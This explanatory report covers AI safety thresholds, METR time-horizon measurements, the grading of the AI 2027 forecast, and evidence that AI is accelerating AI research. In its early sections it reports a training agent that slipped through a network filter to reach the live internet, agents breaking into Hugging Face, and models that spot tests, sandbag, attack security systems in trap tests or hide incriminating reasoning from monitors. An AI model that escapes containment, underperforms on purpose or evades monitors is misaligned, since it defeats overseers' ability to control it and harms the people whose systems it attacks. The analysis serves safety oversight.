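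A failure to keep an agent off the internet, not a capability threshold, triggered the September pause. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety argument had assumed both that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites, so public pressure may also have played a part.

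Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. By November a central system could cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Under the much slower procedures announced in August, monitors would aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was false before they had to stop the run (Fortune, 2026).

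It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development of Critical models until it had specified adequate safeguards. Some training of Astra continued throughout August under the new controls. The promise allowed this if OpenAI had already specified the controls and they were adequate, but OpenAI both wrote that condition and decided when it had met it. It released Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring the model Critical and 27 days after first saying that it might be.

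OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and the company was still working on a framework for this.

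### When a model suspects a test

All of these decisions rely on tests, and a test is less convincing if the model can tell that it is taking one. Models often suspect this because test tasks tend to be tidier than real work, or to tempt them more obviously to misbehave. They might then do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than they otherwise would.

Suppose 100 of 200 models have a dangerous ability. A test detects the ability in 90% of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that do not. Now suppose half of the dangerous models recognise the test and hide the ability.

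| | Dangerous models that pass as safe | Harmless models that pass as safe | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model hides its ability | 10 | 95 | 10% |
| Half of the dangerous models hide it | 55 | 95 | 37% |

A reassuring result becomes much weaker evidence, but when the test finds the ability, the chance that the model has it falls only from 95% to 90%. The problem therefore affects judgements that a model remains below a threshold, but not Astra's Critical rating, because Astra could not have faked a working attack on a browser.

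Tests of behaviour are even more vulnerable. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set traps to see whether a model given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests without production safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra's result could mean that it is better behaved or that it is better at recognising traps.

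Suspicion does not prove that a model will hide anything. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, but largely in experiments that told it to evade them. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. OpenAI had promised in its framework to either find a way around deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, or assume the highest ability that the model might plausibly have. The second option is safer, but a company that always assumed the worst would treat every strong model as having crossed the danger threshold, so the test would hardly matter.

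### Measuring ability and prompting action

The cybersecurity thresholds were informative as measurements. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, five months before its agents broke into another company. OpenAI had warned in its framework in April 2025 that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring. The evidence on the biology thresholds is inconclusive. They correctly showed that models had learned a great deal, but nobody has established how much that knowledge helps an amateur. Years without an attack would not settle the question, because good safeguards would produce the same result.

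The thresholds worked best at triggering precautions that a company could afford. Anthropic says that ASL-3 led it to build more accurate filters for dangerous requests, and that it met the standard at a reasonable cost. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A company without written thresholds might have done less.

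The thresholds did not prevent the July break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, so some runs in which a model used tools were not monitored. The rules for a High model required protection against misaligned behaviour in large-scale internal deployment, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested. The broadest halt, in September, followed a containment failure that no capability rating would have revealed. A threshold for stopping could instead be based on incidents, such as an agent reaching a network it should not. Incidents are easier to verify than abilities, but such a threshold could not warn of the first incident.

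Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but it concluded in its February assessment that this had mostly not happened. Astra's Critical rating was a far less ambiguous signal than anything in biology, and by late September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slowdown. That month President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

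## The dated markers of the AI 2027 scenario

Scenario writers put dates on their predictions, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic put none on their danger thresholds, so a model cannot reach a threshold early or late. Scenario writers describe one path into the future in enough detail to compare it with events as they happen. If events follow that path but more slowly, the writers lengthen the rest of the timeline in proportion to get new dates.

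The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up AI research. The AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises a later post in which Kokotajlo's team pointed out that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

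Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used trend lines instead of a story in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He expected computing power and methods each to improve about threefold a year, which together would increase effective computing about tenfold a year. That is close to the factor of 10.7 that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast had missed.

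A scorecard from mid-2026 rated three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. Investment had exceeded his projections. He was clearly wrong that open models would fade, since the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading closed models. His prediction of AGI by 2027 was still open.

### Grading the first nine months

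In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, until October. By this rough count, valuation moved at a third of the predicted pace.

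| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. The best score started at 72%, and AI made about a fifth of the gain that AI 2027 predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was roughly 65% as fast as predicted. They later added that preliminary data suggested 75% by July 2026.

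The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. The individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace. For example, if those seven were at 95% and the other eight, spread over four other categories, were at 55%, the average would be 74% across predictions but 63% across categories.

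Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because they were less certain about what a given amount of computing would achieve than about how much computing would be available. Their reason is sensible, but the choice moves the forecast by many months. The table shows the scenario's takeoff, which runs from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, stretched to match each pace.

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
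|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | Around the end of 2029 |

Stretching the timeline also assumes that whatever slowed progress in 2025 will keep slowing it by the same amount. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow further, so they moved their forecast for the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

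A single figure for pace also hides differences between areas. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, about a year before AI did something similar in the scenario. Someone protecting a power grid who relied on the 65% figure would have overestimated how much time they had.

### How to measure a time horizon

The scenario's most important technical marker comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Its time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

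1. METR pays experts in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt tasks that a computer can score automatically. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one expert needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
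4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which one can write as:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

- *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds.
- *t* is how long the task takes a person.
- *h* is the 50% time horizon.
- *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

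OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which makes *b* about 0.8. By this curve, GPT-5 has a chance of about 89% of succeeding at a ten-minute task and about 26% at an eight-hour one.

A horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take human experts about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster. The agent's even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and its chance on a particular task can be very different. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The experts start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares two hours of its tasks with what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time.

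Researchers find a doubling time by plotting the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic vertical scale, where each doubling takes up the same distance. If the points lie near a straight line, its slope gives the doubling time.

### From one hour to 27

The longest 50% horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached as much as 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. METR's own estimate of the doubling time in November was 3.6 months.

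| When METR reported it | Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 h | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | – | 3 h 6 min |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 h | – |

The later figures are much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that interval spans about 13 months of progress. The estimates were imprecise because there were too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that even its expanded task set was nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it. When models fail so few tasks, small choices in the analysis affect the estimates more. In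 March METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, and in May it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

The November figure comes from a new set of tasks, many of them far longer. METR also tried tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure therefore applies to work whose answers a computer can check, like the mathematics that AI mastered in 2026.

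The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

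The growth rate could also be biased. If METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent models would seem to have improved less than they did.

A tenfold increase in task length may also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two and thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours. Models would have seemed to improve unusually fast while their time horizons were between two and thirty minutes.

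### When would AI do a year's work?

If the 50% horizon was 27 hours on 20 November 2026 and keeps doubling at a constant rate, a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is 2.6 doublings away, and a year (about 2,000 hours) is 6.2.

METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. Since 2024, the doubling time was 109 days on the older task set and 89 days on the set METR introduced in January 2026.

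| Doubling time | One month of work | One year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | July 2027 | May 2028 |
| 109 days | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| 196 days | April 2028 | March 2030 |

Using recent rather than long-run growth moves the one-year date by as much as 22 months, while an error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting level moves it by only about four months at the middle rate. Forecasters faced the same choice of growth rate in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. The faster rate predicted the following year's growth more accurately.

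Even a constant doubling time is an assumption. An AI that could do any task would have an unlimited horizon, so Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect each doubling eventually to take less time than the last. There is very little data on how strong this effect is, and changing one parameter in their model can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

The bigger dispute is over how well the time horizon applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes there 80% of the time. A reconstruction of METR's measure from other benchmark scores gave 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. Naam found that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

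Part of this gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection that Naam answers in an addendum. If 15% of requests at every length are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the curve for GPT-5, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five. That effect is too small to explain the gap between 26.7 hours and 12 minutes, and METR has also found that agents do worse on messy tasks. A horizon of one working year is therefore not a reason to expect an AI employee.

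### What other forecasters expected

Others besides Kokotajlo's team made numerical forecasts. The 421 people who forecast OpenAI's risk ratings for 2025 also forecast scores on five benchmarks, the revenue of three AI companies and public opinion. Most of them had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

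| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
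| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, except the one for Cybench. Some people had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would attract scrutiny. The SWE-bench forecast was too high, as was the one in *AI 2027*.

Forecasters predicted only about half of the actual revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies were already at about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even from the correct figure, threefold growth, the most that many of them assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. The forecasters expected fast progress but still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. They overestimated public concern, which they expected to rise to more than three times its actual level.

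People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. A year of accurate benchmark forecasts is therefore weak evidence about whose long-range view to trust.

In January, Cotra made ten forecasts for 2026, which she reviewed in August on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). In each of five areas, she gave an easier feat an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one a 20% chance. Based on her probabilities, the expected number of successes was five.

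| Area | Feat with an 80% chance | Feat with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | *Pokémon*, as well as a ten-year-old: done | *Slay the Spire 2*, as well as a practised top player: not done |
| Logistics | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding for 100 guests: far off |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A film of festival quality: not done |
| Making games | A simple two-hour game: probably done | A ten-hour game of high quality: not done |
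| Mathematics | The hardest Olympiad problem of 2026: done | A paper for a top journal: done in spirit |

With more than four months left, AI had clearly managed two of the ten feats and probably four. Cotra judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She doubted that this should raise her probability of extreme outcomes by much, because she had chosen feats that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. The birthday party and the wedding fit that explanation, since each step is simple but the whole job needs reliability and judgement over weeks.

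Cotra had also forecast the 50% time horizon for the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and a range of 15 to 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is slightly above her original median. The comparison is rough because the task set had changed, but she may have given up on a good forecast too quickly.

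A larger panel's forecasts of the 80% horizon fared worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, already close to both year-end forecasts.

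### The markers for the end of 2026

In its February grading, the AI Futures Project named three of the scenario's numbers for the end of 2026 as ones to watch. In the scenario, the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI has an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). That is 9% short of the marker. A figure of $70 billion had circulated widely in September, but Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. OpenAI therefore falls just short of the marker or passes it easily, depending on how partner sales are counted, which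 the scenario's writers did not specify.

To meet the valuation marker, OpenAI would have to be worth five times its October 2025 value by the end of 2026. The marker applies to whichever company leads, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. A stock-market price is easier to check than a valuation from a private funding round, but it rises and falls with interest rates and investors' moods.

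The time-horizon marker is the easiest to score, although it is set at 80% reliability and METR's November figure is for 50%. The marker is three working weeks, or about 120 hours. The best 50% horizon was 27 hours, and an 80% horizon is always shorter, so public models had not come close. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as it was for GPT-5, the best 80% horizon is about five hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach three weeks in about April 2028. If the starting point is instead the 26.7 hours that Naam quotes, the date would be about May 2027.

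| Marker for the end of 2026 | Position in early December | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of $55 billion | OpenAI at $50 billion, or $70 billion in September on a broader count | Roughly on pace |
| Valuation of $2.5 trillion | OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025 | Undecided |
| 80% time horizon of three working weeks | Probably between 5 and 27 hours | Behind |

The scenario's writers have given different versions of the last marker. The three-week horizon comes from a central path in their original model. In their newer model, a path that matches the speed of *AI 2027* reaches a horizon of about a year by the same date.

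An error in the original graph had already caused confusion, because its curve did not match the model's predictions. In August 2025 a reader noted in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, that the curve reached four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The reader called this strong evidence against the model. By February, the 80% horizon had moved at 66% of the pace shown by the erroneous curve, but at 104% of the pace on a central path from the model.

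### Later in 2025, much earlier in 2026

During 2025, the writers moved their forecasts later. SWE-bench scores were disappointing, there was no large jump in ability, and the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up programmers. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

Then the dates began to move earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were doubling faster. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly. Its authors admitted that nobody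 knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. They felt "somewhat more confident" after adding methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

Less than three months later, they sharply shortened their timelines. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a speed-up that came five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4%. All of them now expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, the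 most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

A good forecast can move later and then earlier, because forecasters who could predict how the next piece of evidence would change their forecast should already have changed it. In February the team had also put measurements of AI's effect on research first in its list of things to watch, so it did not seize on whatever evidence was dramatic. The changes in 2025 and April 2026 matched the direction of the measurements.

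The size of the November change is harder to defend because it depends so heavily on one report. Suppose someone gave fast automation a 10% chance before the report, and thought there was a 30% chance that METR would report such a speed-up if automation was fast and a 4% chance if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 7.5, which raises the 10% to 45%. But if the evidence is so hard to interpret that METR might have reached the same estimate 15% of the time without fast automation, the ratio is only 2, and the 10% rises to 18%.

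Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is closer to the truth. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace would not have surprised METR. The forecasters had seen enough to take the possibility seriously, but probably not enough for all of them to agree on 2027. The forecasters' surprise suggests that the confidence they had gained in August was misplaced.

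The scenario's main prediction can't be judged until the end of 2027. Its markers were a useful guide to the general speed of progress, since most of what it predicted for 2025 happened, though often late. They have been much less useful for timing. In February 2026 the AI 2027 team's measurements suggested that a takeoff would begin between late 2027 and mid-2028, but by November the team thought it might be only months away. If the November forecast is right, anyone who delayed preparing because of the February estimate lost nine months.

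## AI doing AI research as the decisive sign

The AI 2027 team's November forecast relied heavily on a single measurement of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The argument for tracking that speedup is sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

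Good also wrongly thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. People still use his argument, and Vinge's Singularity is essentially the same idea.

Many forecasters treat AI doing AI research as the decisive sign because it could make all the other signs appear sooner. Unlike a narrow skill such as folding laundry, the ability to improve AI could be used to improve every other ability, including ones the AI lacks. This could also happen inside a single company, months before economic output or interest rates changed.

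"Unquestionably" was too strong, though, because an explosion happens only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose the first generation of AI takes a year to develop, and each later generation needs twice as much research as the one before. If each generation triples the speed of research, the next three take 8 months, 5 months and less than 4 months. If each makes research only 1.5 times as fast, they take 16, 21 and 28 months, so progress slows even though AI contributes more and more.

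### A tenfold speed-up that adds 17%

When AI speeds up coding, research as a whole speeds up by much less, and the same is true of software releases. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the research gets done only about 1.8 times as fast, assuming the other work takes as long as before.

1. The researcher now needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time for the same work, and so works 1.8 times as fast.
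2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments need computing power. If the two matter equally and computing power grows no faster than before, methods improve √1.8 = 1.35 times as fast.
3. Better models come from better methods and from larger training runs. If each normally provides half of the progress, and training runs grow no faster than before, overall progress is (1 + 1.35)/2 = 1.17 times as fast.

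If coding took no time at all, the result would still be only 1.21.

The last two steps follow Cotra's reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), but she worked in the opposite direction, from overall progress back to researcher speed. For overall progress to double, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. She raised this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

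Other estimates of how much labour must speed up to double progress differ widely. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. Anthropic had estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which would mean about fortyfold if its staff were four times as productive. A company whose researchers work five times as fast might therefore have doubled its progress or still be far from doing so.

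The first step may also be too pessimistic. When code takes little effort to produce, a researcher can try twenty ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to try, so code can partly replace other work. If the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1 and each gets half of the researcher's time, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. If half of the new code is padding, the researcher is only twice as productive.

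### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve. He expected people to keep deciding what a program should do and how to design it, at least for a time. The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and, less firmly, March 2026.

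He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, the forecast failed. Only a little over 60% of American computing and publishing firms used AI at all in late 2026, so AI can hardly have been writing 90% of the world's code a year earlier.

Amodei's forecast was more accurate inside Anthropic. The company's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into its codebase in the low single digits before February 2025 and above 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's leaders had already claimed 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, the company put Claude's share of its code contributions at over 90%. If scripts and experimental code are excluded, Anthropic probably reached Amodei's 90% between eight months and a year late.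 If they are included, he may have been right on time, and he said in October 2025 that he had been.

Either way, the forecast was right that AI would soon write most of the code at a leading laboratory. AI's share rose from "low single digits" to 90% in a year and a half.

### An intern by September 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*).

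On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met its first goal, a research intern, "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time had been less than the human total. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record, although the company also had much more computing power. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems after attendance fell.

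None of this shows how good an intern the system is. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night and fails raises the figure as much as one that succeeds. Among the tasks that an AI classifier judged successful and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention, and OpenAI's definition includes longer tasks than these.

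OpenAI probably met its modest definition of an intern, since human interns also need correcting. But the company chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result itself. It is not yet known whether OpenAI will meet its March 2028 goal of a system that could set its own research questions.

### METR's trials

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

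Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown applies to people who knew their code extremely well and to tools that are now very old. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed remains more relevant, because companies still rely on asking staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that another staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed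 the questions.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR did not trust these figures, because AI had become too popular for the design to work. Some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it was hard to time people who ran several agents at once.

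The true speed-up was probably larger than the trial showed, but nobody can tell by how much. A better trial would need a company to choose at random which of its staff can use AI, which means deliberately slowing some of them down.

### Anthropic speeds up and Google does not

Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, as opposed to how much code it writes. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, September 2026) reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so some of the increase could reflect how the models rate such work.

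Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own case, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

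Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow without help, so AI may be helping a lot even if the index is steady. Kavukcuoglu was also talking to the press about a product, and gave no measurement to compare with October's.

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models. They measured progress with an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including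 other companies' models gave 1.4.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

| Measure | Date | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
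| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Old tools, and developers who knew the code very well |
| METR's second trial | From August 2025 | Tasks took 4% to 18% less time | Developers withheld tasks where AI helped most |
| Anthropic's staff poll | March 2026 | Four times the output | People misjudge their own speed |
| Agent time at OpenAI | August 2026 | 3.1 workdays per human workday | Includes failed work |
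| Research that Claude led | August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| Anthropic code that Claude wrote | September 2026 | Over 90% | Ignores the value of the code |
| Google DeepMind's index | October 2026 | No significant speed-up | Can hide AI's help if ideas are getting harder to find |
| METR's estimate for Anthropic | October 2026 | Progress 1.9 times as fast | Mostly about well-specified tasks |

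### Code that no person wrote or reviewed

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of its effect on progress. AI wrote most of the code at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but METR found that progress had roughly doubled at one company, while the other company found no significant change.

Part of the reason is that people write more code when AI makes it easy. Discussing the 90% forecast, Redwood Research guessed that engineers at that level would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets them produce a lot of very low-value code. Anthropic's code output per engineer was 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and over 45 times in the third. If the company used the same counting method both times, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but nobody has suggested that research increased as much.

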